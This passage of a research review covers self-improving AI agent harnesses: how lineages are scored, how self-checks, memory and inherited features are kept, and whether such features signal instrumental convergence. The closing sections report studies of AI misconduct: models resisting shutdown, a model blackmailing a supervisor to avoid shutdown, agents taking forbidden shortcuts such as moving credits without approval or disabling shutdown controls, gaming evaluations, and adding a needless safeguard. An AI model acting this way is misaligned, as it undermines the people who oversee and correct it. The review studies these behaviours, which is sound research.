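An agent that has just built a memory may score no higher than its parent, so comparing the scores of agents with and without memory could miss the benefit entirely. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how misleading such scores are. They define an agent's metaproductivity as the expected performance of the best agent that the search will eventually find among that agent and its descendants. (Harris's lineage exponent is a similar idea for endless lineages.)

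On two programming benchmarks, the score-based measures that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with metaproductivity. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in metaproductivity between agents.

Wang and colleagues replaced it with a measure that pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimated metaproductivity = tests passed by the whole lineage / tests taken by the whole lineage

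Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 9 and 6 of 20. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 27/60, or 0.45. Agent B passes 9 of 20, but its two children each pass 12 of 20, so its estimate is 33/60, or 0.55. A rule based on individual scores would select A as the next parent, while a rule based on the pooled estimate would select B.

The pooled measure correlated with metaproductivity at 0.78 and 0.63. A system that used it to choose parents reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.33% and 50% for two earlier systems, and needed less than half the computing time.

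To find out whether memory helps agents improve, researchers should compare the descendants of agents with and without it. But a pooled score reflects everything a lineage inherits, so memory could appear to help only because it was inherited alongside another feature that causes the improvement.

### Checks that helped and checks that hurt

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) recorded the effects of many individual features. Its program, also called Vestrum, reads an agent's failed attempts, finds where each error began, and changes the component responsible. It modified two existing harnesses: Claude Code, a coding agent, and General Agentic Memory (GAM), a published memory system. Because researchers designed the procedure, its choices are better evidence of which features help than of which ones agents add unprompted.

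The modified harnesses did better on new tasks in all five settings. On UltraHorizon, where an agent has to discover hidden rules through long experiments, the average score rose from 47.6 to 59.8. On LoCoMo, which asks questions about long conversations, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.9%.

Vestrum tried many ways of making agents check their own work, and the timing of the check turned out to matter a great deal. These are some results from development on LoCoMo and on AMA-Bench, which asks questions about an agent's past actions:

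| Check | Benchmark | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each new note with its source | AMA-Bench | Repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined | Yes |
| Re-check every final answer | AMA-Bench | Fixed 5 answers and broke 9 | No |
| Re-check answers to counting and state questions only | AMA-Bench | Fixed 6 answers and broke 4 | No, a later design replaced it |
| Audit every final answer | LoCoMo | Improved 2 answers and made 6 worse | No |

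In three of the six harmful changes on LoCoMo, the auditor replaced a correct answer with a hedge. Parashar and colleagues note that earlier research also found models often turn correct answers into wrong ones when they try to correct themselves without outside feedback. A note can be checked against a source, and a mistake caught at that stage can't spread to later answers.

The LoCoMo record also shows that a total score can easily mislead. A version of the harness with two such auditors scored 0.822 over two conversations, compared with 0.803 for the version Vestrum kept, so the totals alone would suggest that the auditors helped. Parashar and colleagues found the damage the auditors did by answering the same question from the same evidence with and without each one.

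After development, they switched off the surviving checks and ran the test tasks again. The UltraHorizon figures cover only its grid episodes:

| Benchmark | Original GAM | Modified harness without its checks | Full modified harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraHorizon | 56.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| LoCoMo | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% |

The checks account for about half of the improvement in both cases, and removing them lowered the score in all three repetitions. This is direct evidence that checking can cause improvement on new tasks. However, these checks run while an agent solves a task, whereas self-monitoring in a self-improving agent compares one version with the next, which might work better or worse.

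Vestrum's own notes are closer to a meta-capability. After each round, it writes lessons about which proposals worked, and it reads them before making new proposals. In the round that produced the harness for Terminal-Bench, a set of software tasks, the new version gained 16 checks that Claude Code had always failed and lost one. When Parashar and colleagues repeated the round without the lessons from the first two, the new version gained 10 checks and lost none, but it cost 1.6 times as much to run as Claude Code, over their limit of 1.5. The notes probably helped, but with only one search with the lessons and one without, the difference could be due to chance.

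### When memory helps

Memory usually improves an agent's results when something controls what goes into it. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), disabling an agent's memory lowered its average score from 83.09 to 77.34. The score was even lower than with no memory, at 73.38, when the agent kept its memory but updated its records with a generic procedure instead of the specialised one. The change also affected a map of workflow steps, so poor records may not be the only cause.

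*AEL* (2026) gives similar evidence. An agent that stored its experiences and reflected on them scored 2.13, compared with 1.68 when it only stored them. Adding a component that turned experiences into reusable skills then lowered the score by 1.11, which *AEL* attributes to the skills fitting the training conditions too closely. Other additions, such as letting the agent evolve its planning method, did even more harm, because the run's 208 episodes were too few for the gains from exploration to make up for the time spent on it.

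A growing store of functions also needs maintenance. When *ModularRSI* (2026) removed the component that merges duplicate functions and picks the relevant ones, accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 52.43% to 49.81%. If each of the benchmark's 89 tasks was attempted three times, which would match these percentages, the difference is seven successes out of 267 attempts and could easily be noise.

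Even a careful record may not help with new cases. *Asclepius* (2026) describes clinical agents with an operating manual that evolves from experience. Their overall score was 0.12 points higher with the evolved manual across all cases (p = 0.36), but only 0.02 higher on cases held back for testing (p = 0.88). Parashar and colleagues also cite a study finding that evolved edits are often memorised fixes for particular tasks.

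Self-monitoring can go out of date in a similar way. The program in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) diagnoses an agent's failures with a rubric, a list of criteria that it revises as the agent changes. Removing the rubric lowered the average score on held-out tasks from 53.7 to 45.8. Never revising the first rubric was worse than having none, probably because it kept the focus on problems the agent had already solved. In Lo and Zhao's model, an evaluator with the wrong target similarly steers the agent in the wrong direction.

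The evidence on budget tracking is very thin. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a run in which the improvement procedure no longer took costs into account, and new versions went back to adding observations and checks. In two of the four generations, 52 and 50 test episodes ran out of requests, compared with 42 under the version the procedure had kept. This was only one run. It also concerned requests within a task, whereas the planning code in the Hyperagents runs dealt with the number of edits left.

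### How useless changes get accepted

Vestrum accepted at least one feature that apparently did nothing. Its edit gate stops an agent from changing a program until the agent has written down what the change must preserve and written a script to test it. The gate was one of the four additions that together gained the 16 checks on Terminal-Bench. But another of the four already told agents to do both first, so the gate had nothing to block. Vestrum's own analysis rated the gate harmful on one task. Vestrum kept it because it accepts or rejects the group as a whole.

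Testing changes one at a time doesn't solve the problem if scores are noisy. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, and an edit makes no difference. The scores before and after the edit will still typically differ by several points, and a rule that accepts any increase would accept the edit about 46% of the time. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind, keeping a valid change whenever its measured benefit is above zero. Requiring significance at the 5% level helps, but if an agent tries 20 useless edits, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

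Keeping only the best version so far can also make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 50%, measured with a standard error of 3 points. The highest measured score will average about 55.6%, and a chart of the best score so far will climb and never fall. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a steady climb from 45.3% to 55.8% on ten hard legal tasks using a rule like this, while the scores of individual versions swung by several points. That system also audits each gain before keeping it, so much of the rise may be real. But the steadiness of the climb comes from the rule and would appear even if nothing had improved.

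Testing an edit only on the tasks that prompted it is riskier still. If the agent above tried its failed tasks again without any edit, it would solve about half of them. An edit can also fix some tasks while breaking others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the overall effect into these two parts. When every task is simply solved or failed, their result comes to:

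overall change = failure rate × share of failures fixed − success rate × share of successes broken

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit fixes a quarter of those failures, which raises its success rate by 10 points. If the edit also breaks 10% of the tasks the agent used to solve, the agent loses 6 points, for a net gain of 4. If it breaks 20%, the agent loses 12 points, for a net loss of 2. Testing the edit only on the tasks the agent had failed would give the same result in both cases.

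Cai and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The estimated gain from failed tasks must be at least τ, and the average change on tasks the agent used to solve, counting gains and losses alike, must be at most δ. The thresholds must also leave a margin after allowing for measurement error:

guaranteed gain = τ − error in the gain − (1 − failure rate + its error) × (δ + error in the change)

For example, τ could be 10 points, δ 5 points and the failure rate 40%. If each of the two estimates is off by at most 3 points and the failure rate by at most 2 points, the guaranteed gain is 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.62 × 0.08, or about 2 points. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that the rule adopts a change whose true gain is smaller than the guaranteed gain. The proof requires fresh reference data after each adoption, because measurements of the old agent do not describe its replacement.

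The rule would also reject many useful changes. As an agent improves, fewer failures remain to fix, while the allowance for damage and error stays about the same. If δ is 5 points and the errors add up to another 5, the rule cannot approve anything once the agent solves about 90.5% of its tasks. A memory that adds half a point per edit would probably fail the rule at any stage, even if the total benefit over 50 edits were large.

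The Hyperagents system stores almost any child agent that runs, so such features can survive in its archive. But for the same reason, finding a feature there is very weak evidence that it helps.

### Removing one feature at a time

Nobody seems to have taken evolved agents from many separate runs, removed one meta-capability at a time, and measured how well they improve without it. The memory studies above usually tested one system, and most of the components they removed were designed by researchers. Zhang and colleagues used agents from five runs but removed the whole meta agent.

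Feng and colleagues point out that a series of improvements can go well because the improver is good or because it started from a favourable position. To separate the two, they restore the position from which an earlier search began, run the old and new improvers from there, and compare the gains. If the old improver gains 6 points and the new one gains 8, the estimated benefit of the new improver is 2 points. They repeat this from a second position and average the results.

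The same method would work for memory. A researcher could copy an evolved agent, remove the memory from the copy, repair any code that called it, and give both versions the same starting task agent and 50 rounds. The task agent should already produce readable answers, so that format fixes don't account for most of the improvement. Resetting the meta agent's code each round, as Zhang and colleagues did, would stop it from adding the memory back, but its notes would have to be kept. The researcher should also remove a similar amount of unrelated code from another copy, to check whether deleting that much code does damage by itself.

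Detecting a smaller effect takes more lineages. In the transfer test, the five runs with both parts had a standard deviation of about 0.04. If runs with and without memory varied by the same amount, independently of each other, about 27 lineages would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Testing memory, self-monitoring and budget tracking separately would then take 108 runs, including 27 with nothing removed. Based on the token use that Zhang and colleagues report, those runs would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

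Removing features one at a time could still give the wrong answer if one can substitute for another. An agent without its memory file might get the same information from its performance tracker. Suppose improvement@50 is 0.63 with both, 0.62 without the memory file, 0.61 without the tracker, and 0.10 without either. Single removals would make each feature look nearly useless, although the agent needs at least one of them. The experiment would therefore also have to remove features in pairs.

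## Which features agents keep and pass on

In an archive that never deletes old versions, new agents keep inheriting a feature only if agents that have it keep becoming parents and their children don't remove it. How many agents inherit the feature therefore depends partly on the shape of the family tree. Suppose each edit has a 10% chance of deleting a memory tool. After a chain of 20 edits, the latest version has only a 12% chance of still having the tool. But if 20 children all come directly from one ancestor that has it, about 18 of them will have it.

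Real family trees can look much like the second case. Yan, Hou and colleagues (*The View from Nowhere*, 2026) evolved coding agents for 20 generations, each with two parents and two children. One early agent, which solved 43 of the 60 practice tasks, was a parent of 30 of the 36 later children, although other agents in the archive solved all 60. About half of those 30 children would have inherited its code, while the rest only had access to its records.

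The rule for choosing parents explains why. It comes from an earlier system that Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) describe in *Group-Evolving Agents*:

priority = share of tasks solved × √novelty

Novelty is the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the set of tasks an agent solves and the sets its four nearest neighbours solve. An agent's priority is the share of tasks it solves times the square root of its novelty. Suppose one agent solves all 60 tasks and its four neighbours each solve 58. Its priority is 1 × √0.017, or 0.13. Another agent solves only 43, and its four neighbours each solve those 43 and 14 more. Its priority is 0.72 × √0.131, or 0.26, so the system ranks the weaker agent higher.

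Every feature in that agent's code then gets many chances to spread, including those that do nothing. The choice was still reasonable, because the early agent produced three of the run's four perfect scorers.

### Letting features cross between lineages

In Group-Evolving Agents, the two parents in each generation pool their records, which contain each parent's code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the logs and result of that attempt. Each parent studies the pooled records and then edits a copy of its own code. Unlike agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine, these agents can see each other's code changes.

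Weng and colleagues compared a system with sharing between agents to a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without it. Both produced the same number of agents with the same models. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified with sharing and 56.7% without it. On Polyglot, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. The two systems also choose parents by different rules, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

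The record of individual tools is more direct evidence of copying. Weng and colleagues list nine tools that drove the improvement. The best agent in the run with sharing had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent in the run without sharing had only five. The other four existed in separate branches of that run's archive and could not be passed on to it. They also report that the best agent had 17 ancestors with sharing and nine without, but this is less informative because giving each child two parents adds ancestors even if nothing useful is passed on.

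They also put bugs into agents' code and counted the rounds it took to repair them. Agents paired with a relative whose code worked needed 1.4 rounds on average, while agents working alone needed 5. We would expect this from research on replication from a template, since the faulty agent could check its code against a working example.

Yan and colleagues drew on the whole population instead of two parents. When a parent is about to change, another agent compares how every earlier version handled one task. It reports how often each outcome occurred, offers one observation of at most 60 words, and names up to three files to inspect. In one case, ten of 17 versions had submitted an empty answer. Allowing more retries had not reliably fixed this, so the new version checked for an empty answer and tried a limited number of repairs.

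With the same models, starting program and rule for choosing parents, this method reached 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 96.7% on Polyglot, compared with 68.9% and 90.8% for Group-Evolving Agents. Yan and colleagues also propose a measure of how well successes spread:

consolidation rate = tasks the child solves / tasks that both parents failed but another earlier agent solved

The rate's numerator counts only tasks that are also in its denominator. On Polyglot, the rate was 72.9% with population-wide evidence and 44.6% with Group-Evolving Agents. On SWE-bench, the rates were 35.6% and 33.1%, respectively, and the results of individual runs overlapped.

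A child can also solve such a task by luck or with a fix of its own, so this measure isn't a count of copied features. Luck could account for a fair number of these successes. When Yan and colleagues tested the best agent from Group-Evolving Agents five times, it solved every Polyglot practice task at least once, but solved only 85% of them all five times. A parent may therefore fail a task it would have solved on another attempt.

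*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into cells, one for each combination of where a change acts, such as the prompt or the control code, and which failure it addresses. A new harness replaces an old one only if both belong to the same cell and the new one scores higher. A fix for a rare problem can therefore survive even if fixes for common problems raise the score much more. A language model then invents new changes or combines changes from different cells.

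Success on new tasks rose by 5.1 to 15.4 percentage points across seven benchmarks, and six of the gains were statistically significant. On most benchmarks, the best harness combined changes from more than one cell.

### What crossed over

The features that spread in these systems mostly help agents solve tasks. In Group-Evolving Agents, they included better editing tools, a tool for extracting pieces of code, and changes to how the agent runs tests. In HarnessBank, the two that recurred were a way to recover when the model uses up its reasoning allowance and returns nothing, and a check before the agent finishes.

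The top three agents in Group-Evolving Agents shared three changes, which were credited with gains of 10, 10 and 22 points. These gains were the same in all three agents, which suggests that the agents inherited the same edits and so provide one observation rather than three.

This evidence does not show whether memory files or performance trackers spread between lineages. Yan and colleagues did not let agents edit the code that runs evaluation and coordinates the evolution, and Luo and colleagues allow for the same kind of restriction. Features that help an agent improve itself therefore had little room to appear. The final check in HarnessBank, like Vestrum's checks, works only within a task.

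The copied features often worked with other language models. Weng and colleagues found that their best agent beat the starting agent with every GPT and Claude model they tried. Yan and colleagues ran their best Polyglot agent with seven other models, and it scored an average of 25.7 points higher than the starting agent.

Luo and colleagues found that a feature transfers only if the new model has the problem it fixes. On competition mathematics, the recovery feature added 11.7 points to the score of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for which it evolved, and 11.0 to that of a larger Qwen model that also reasoned for too long. It lowered the score of Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned too little, by 1.5 points. A change that made Gemini reason more raised its score by 15.3 points, but adding that change to the larger Qwen model's evolved harness lowered that model's score by 15.7.

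These results are compatible because almost any model benefits from a better editing tool or a check for empty answers, whereas a correction for one model's bad habit can harm another. If the same holds for meta-capabilities, a plain record of past scores should carry over to a new model more easily than advice based on one model's mistakes.

### Too much to copy

Access to more experience does not always help. On Polyglot, Yan and colleagues gave the parent a separate summary of every earlier version's attempt, without comparing the attempts. The best agent solved 93.3% of the practice tasks, against 100% with the comparison, though they ran each setup only once.

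*SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn more from one another than from extra practice. Five agents built on models from different companies either saw one another's histories or worked alone with five times as many attempts. In a trading game called DrugWars, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with the group's histories, and Kimi-K2.5 did worse. No agent showed a clear difference on machine-learning research tasks.

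Pan and colleagues then varied what agents could see in the trading game. The five agents' average score was 28.2 with no history, 38.6 with everyone's full history, and 55.4 with only the previous round's best attempt. Full histories contain old failures and distractions as well as useful strategies. Individual results were noisy. DeepSeek, for example, did worse with full histories than with none in this test, although it had gained from them in the main experiment.

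Selection and copying should therefore spread features most reliably where a clear score shows which ones are worth copying. Weng and a colleague told VentureBeat that blind sharing could spread poor-quality experience in fields such as creative writing, where the signals are weaker.

### Firms that kept written lessons

An agent's written memory may affect what else it keeps. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), language models played a company through nine eras of technology from 1990 to 2040. In each era, departments proposed strategies, a critic attacked them and a board decided what the company should become. A judge then described what had happened, or might happen, and added lessons to a Playbook. Later proposals had to cite a lesson from the Playbook or argue against one.

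Ghosh ran this four times and counted how often the company changed its identity:

| Run | Main subject of the lessons | Changes of identity, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technology and market structure | 8 |
| 2 | Market structure and buyers | 8 |
| 3 | Buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 |
| 4 | How to test a business idea | 3 |

The fourth company's lessons were about procedure, such as measuring a baseline and deciding in advance when to stop. It ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years without ever building a product, and each of its three changes extended the same method.

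This looks like inertia, and a plausible reason is that advice to measure a baseline applies in every era, so events rarely contradict it. A lesson about a market, by contrast, can turn out to be wrong when the market changes. In the first run, for example, the judge softened the lesson "suspect comfort" after comfortable options the company had rejected became large businesses.

The evidence is only suggestive. The fourth company also had a more independent critic, which set numerical conditions for stopping each project, and Ghosh attributes much of the company's caution to that critic. The lessons may also have resulted from the company's behaviour, since a company that only runs trials will mostly learn about trials. The other companies had instructions to reinvent themselves by default. Runs 2 to 4 used a different model from run 1 and probably had access to run 1's records, so they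 were not independent repetitions.

### Rules that stay when the agents change

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to an organisational routine built in software, and cites Nelson and Winter. In the Relic system, a team of agents works on one codebase. When the same problem keeps coming up, an agent can propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. If the team adopts the rule, the system turns it into code that assigns responsibility and can block work that doesn't comply. The team can later revise or retire the rule.

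Teams with Relic completed 19.76% of the required groups of features, compared with 14.06% for otherwise similar teams that could not make such rules. The Relic teams also used about 70% more tokens per run. The experiment had 360 runs in total, including runs with single agents and simpler versions of the teams.

Du and colleagues tracked what became of the rules in 60 of the runs. They treated all revisions of a rule as one lineage, and counted a rule as being in sustained use only if the team applied it repeatedly, at different times and to separate pieces of work:

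| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 497 |
| Still in force at the end | 393 |
| Reached sustained use | 280 |
| Linked to other agents' work and independently tested results | 32 |

At least 113 of the rules in force at the end had therefore not reached sustained use, though some may have been too new to do so. The rules not counted in the last row may still have been useful, since one rule's effect on a final result is hard to trace.

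Du and colleagues also tested a set of rules on new agents that had no memory of the work that produced the rules. These agents got 25.4% of the required behaviour right without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them in code. In the Indian mills, by contrast, practices often disappeared when a new manager arrived.

### Features that outlast their usefulness

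The clearest evidence about outdated features comes from experiments that change the task. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) evolved harnesses on one kind of programming task and then on another. Agents that had solved at least 94% of a set of bug-fixing tasks solved almost none of them after five rounds of evolution for writing tests.

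The main reason was a check that rejected any submission that changed non-test files. This check suits an agent that writes tests, but fixing a bug requires changing the program itself. Checks of this general kind accounted for 87.1% of the tasks that agents had once solved but later failed.

When the order was reversed, the evolution procedure also reversed the check, which then required agents to submit a change to the program. This counts against strong inertia, because the check controlled every submission and still changed within five rounds once it conflicted with the current task.

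To see how much harm each kind of feature could do, Zhao and colleagues took their best bug-fixing harness and added features that had evolved for other tasks:

| Added feature | Bug-fixing tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Check that only test files have changed | 0% | 416 seconds |
| Workflow for building new features | 66% | 822 seconds |
| Budget strategy for building new features | 96% | 440 seconds |

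The budget strategy, which included reminders about elapsed time and limits on repeated failures, made the agent 79% slower without changing its score. If the system chose parents only by score, selection would not remove the strategy. The test shows how a budget feature could last while wasting the time it is supposed to save, but not how often agents keep such features, because Zhao and colleagues inserted the strategy themselves.

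Some features never had a purpose. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a language model added a safeguard against a nonexistent violation in 15 of 60 runs. It did so only when harmless input resembled a familiar rule. This fits shared origin, since the model apparently responded to a familiar pattern. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), the original study, found that the safeguard then stayed for good, but its main simulation allowed only additions, so the safeguard could not have been removed.

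Noise can also lead agents to keep useless features. When Luo and colleagues stopped requiring statistically significant gains, two changes with no detectable benefit entered their bank, one of which never ran. Such changes then became parents of new harnesses. The final score did not fall, so a researcher looking only at the score would have missed them.

Programs can also grow quickly. The best agent in Group-Evolving Agents gained 9,663 lines of code in eight rounds of changes on SWE-bench, and Weng and colleagues warn that evolved programs may become hard to understand. Zhao and colleagues started with Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a core of about 100 lines and has solved over 74% of SWE-bench Verified. The models differ, so we can't conclude that the extra code was useless. We also can't tell from the number of lines added how many of them later versions still ran.

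### Deliberate pruning

Agents could avoid some of this clutter by testing old features before keeping them. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that does this for the instructions developers write for the coding agent Claude Code. The tool removes one instruction at a time, runs the agent several times with and without it, and recommends deleting it if removal does no measurable harm.

One set of four instructions raised success by 66.7 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The same instructions added only 5.6 points with the newer, stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which already did most of what they required. Cortex marked two of the four as removable for Sonnet 5.

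Pruning also made mistakes. Cortex reached the expected verdict on six of eight test items. It kept one useless instruction that the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to go worse without it. It never tested another, because it deletes only items it has observed the agent using. This rule protects instructions that agents rarely need, but it also lets completely unused ones stay forever.

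Of the 18 items Cortex kept across four runs, 16 were instructions that loaded automatically when the agent opened a relevant file. Skills, the other kind, work only if the agent decides to open them. When Cortex listed candidate skills on every turn, the agent opened none in 198 attempts. When it listed them only alongside relevant files, the agent opened them in 28 of 66 attempts. This supports the prediction from the mills that automatic checks will outlast optional reviews.

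### What run logs could show

Some systems already record much of the data needed to study retention. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent logs every edit with a prediction of which tasks it will fix or break, and the edit is kept or reversed depending on the next round's results. Anyone with such a log could count how many memory tools an agent added and how many it later removed, and check whether the removals followed poor results.

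With the code and parents of every version, a researcher could also separate copying from reinvention. Systems with two parents are well suited to this, because a child inherits the code of one parent and only sees the records of the other. Among children whose inherited code lacks a feature:

copying effect = share that gain it when the other parent has it − share that gain it when neither parent has it

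Suppose 12 of 30 children (40%) add a performance tracker when the other parent has one, and 5 of 50 (10%) add one when neither parent does. The copying effect is the difference, 30 percentage points, and the 10% estimates how often agents invent a tracker without seeing one in either parent. The researcher should compare children from the same generation, because both trackers and the need for them may become more common over time. In Yan and colleagues' system, the researcher would also have to account for ideas from the rest of the population.

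Researchers could use the same logs to run the inertia test, which checks whether features last longer when more code depends on them. They should count direct children separately from later descendants, or one popular parent could make all its features look durable.

The logs should also show whether each feature ran. Luo and colleagues' system makes every change leave a signal when it runs. Researchers could add the same kind of signal to memory tools, score trackers and budget plans before starting a new experiment.

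## Do memory, self-monitoring and budget tracking indicate instrumental convergence?

People worry about instrumental convergence because it could lead agents to acquire resources, resist shutdown and protect their goals. These behaviors are harmful, and they are harder to find in an agent's code than a harmless memory feature such as a notes file. If agents that had given themselves memory were also more likely to behave this way, researchers could use memory as an early warning.

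### Three requirements for a proxy

A feature has to meet three requirements to indicate instrumental convergence. Agents with different goals should acquire it. Agents that cannot benefit from it should lack it, because otherwise agents may be acquiring it out of habit. And agents that have it should be more likely to show the behaviour of concern than similar agents without it.

The first requirement can conflict with the third. Suppose that 10% of agents will take extra resources when they get the chance, and that 95% of those agents have a memory. If 90% of the other agents also have one, finding a memory in an agent raises its chance of taking extra resources from 10% to only 10.5%. If only 30% of the others have one, the chance rises to 26%. A feature that nearly every agent acquires can be good evidence that agents converge on useful means, but it can't help much to identify which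 agents will take extra resources.

| Feature | Do agents with different goals acquire it? | Is it absent where it can't help? | Does it forecast the behaviour of concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Probably, but the number of runs that invented it is unknown | Untested | Untested |
| Self-monitoring | Probably, with the same gap in the counts | Doubtful, since models also write general advice about checking their work where it can't help | Untested |
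| Budget tracking | Unclear, since some agents ignore time limits that matter to them | Untested, since every agent in Hyperagents had a limited number of rounds | Untested |

### Unrequested but ordinary

One reason to treat these features as evidence of instrumental convergence is that nobody asked for them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems may spontaneously develop what they need for sustained self-improvement once they can modify their own code. The features also served more than one task. In one run, the memory file held notes on both paper review and robot walking, and the performance tracker has a field for the task, so the same code can track several tasks. This fits the part of Bostrom's list about better cognition.

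The tasks were less varied than they seem, however. Reviewing papers and designing robot rewards require different knowledge, but in both cases an agent did well by raising its score on a test it took repeatedly. A record of past scores helps with any objective of that kind. It might be useless to an agent that attempts a task only once or never learns how well it did. The features may therefore be convergent among agents that repeatedly take tests, which is a much narrower claim than Bostrom's. Agents that edit themselves without a reward signal, like those in *SelfSearch*, would make a better comparison.

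Ordinary software has similar features. Web servers keep logs, and word processors save earlier versions of a document. A phone measures its battery and dims its screen when the charge is low, but this doesn't suggest that it will resist shutdown. An agent's memory system differs in that the agent wrote it, but that may only reflect the tendencies of its language model.

Using a budget carefully can substitute for enlarging it, because an agent that plans its remaining rounds well has less need for extra ones. This applies even though budget tracking sounds closer to resource acquisition than memory or self-monitoring does.

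### What the fixed parts of Hyperagents rule out

The agents in Hyperagents had almost no opportunity to pursue convergent instrumental goals. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, so no agent could gain more. They also fixed the evaluator and the task data, so no agent could protect an objective by changing how the system scored its work. In the main runs, agents could not change the rule for choosing parents, so they could not use it to favour their own descendants. They also had no shutdown to resist, because the archive keeps every working version. The code ran in sealed containers with limits on time, memory and computing power, and without general access to the internet.

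Agents did control one resource, since they could call the language model without limit within a round until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that reasons about its computation could even run a small evolutionary search inside a single round. Anyone with the published logs could check whether calls per round rose during a run, and whether they rose most in agents with budget tracking. But agents gave up nothing to make these calls, so an increase would not show that they would make sacrifices for more resources.

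The side experiment with an editable selection rule comes closest to a test of self-preservation, because the newest agent chose the parents for the next round and could have chosen itself every time. None of the rules that Zhang and colleagues print does this. One includes a bonus for recency, which presumably helped the newest agents, but it also gives bonuses for diversity and good performance, and all three are common in search programs.

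The experiment could confirm only the harmless part of the instrumental convergence thesis, so the lack of resource acquisition in these runs is not evidence against the thesis.

Self-improving agents can also game their evaluations by raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks from their agents but acknowledge that agents could still game the scores used during a run. Gaming usually depends on a flaw in one particular evaluation, so it is weak evidence that agents adopt means that would suit almost any goal.

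### Shutdown experiments

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive study of whether language models resist shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model got a message that running the command again would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

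Instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When models were instructed to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was instructed that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

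Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from these results. The models' actions did no significant harm. This was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from a single model. And a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining that they could comply by continuing to run the command. These models still showed no resistance when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them.

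These are good reasons to doubt that the models had a general drive to survive, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. The thesis predicts that an agent with a task will avoid interruption because interruption prevents the task, which plausibly describes what these models did. The experiment is weaker evidence for *convergence* because every model had the same kind of task. It also shows that a competing instruction can easily outweigh a useful means, at least in most of these models.

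Thorstad's argument about robbing a bank applies to shutdown too, since an agent's other goals could outweigh the benefit of staying on.

Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Results from fictional scenarios are hard to interpret because a model may be playing the role that seems to fit the story.

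### Shortcuts that break the rules

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid this problem with seven realistic office tasks in which an agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut. For example, an agent with too little money to keep a cloud service running could request an extension or move credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts included using someone else's account to get a larger computing quota and disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. The prompts never mentioned the shortcuts, and a program checked the system's final state to see whether the agent had taken one.

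They ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each. This gave 1,680 attempts, and agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. These are the rates in six of the conditions, with 210 attempts in each:

| Condition | Shortcuts taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
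| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is direct evidence that usefulness affects the choice. In most conditions agents didn't need the shortcut, since they completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open.

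Blocking that route had the largest effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined the records of all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

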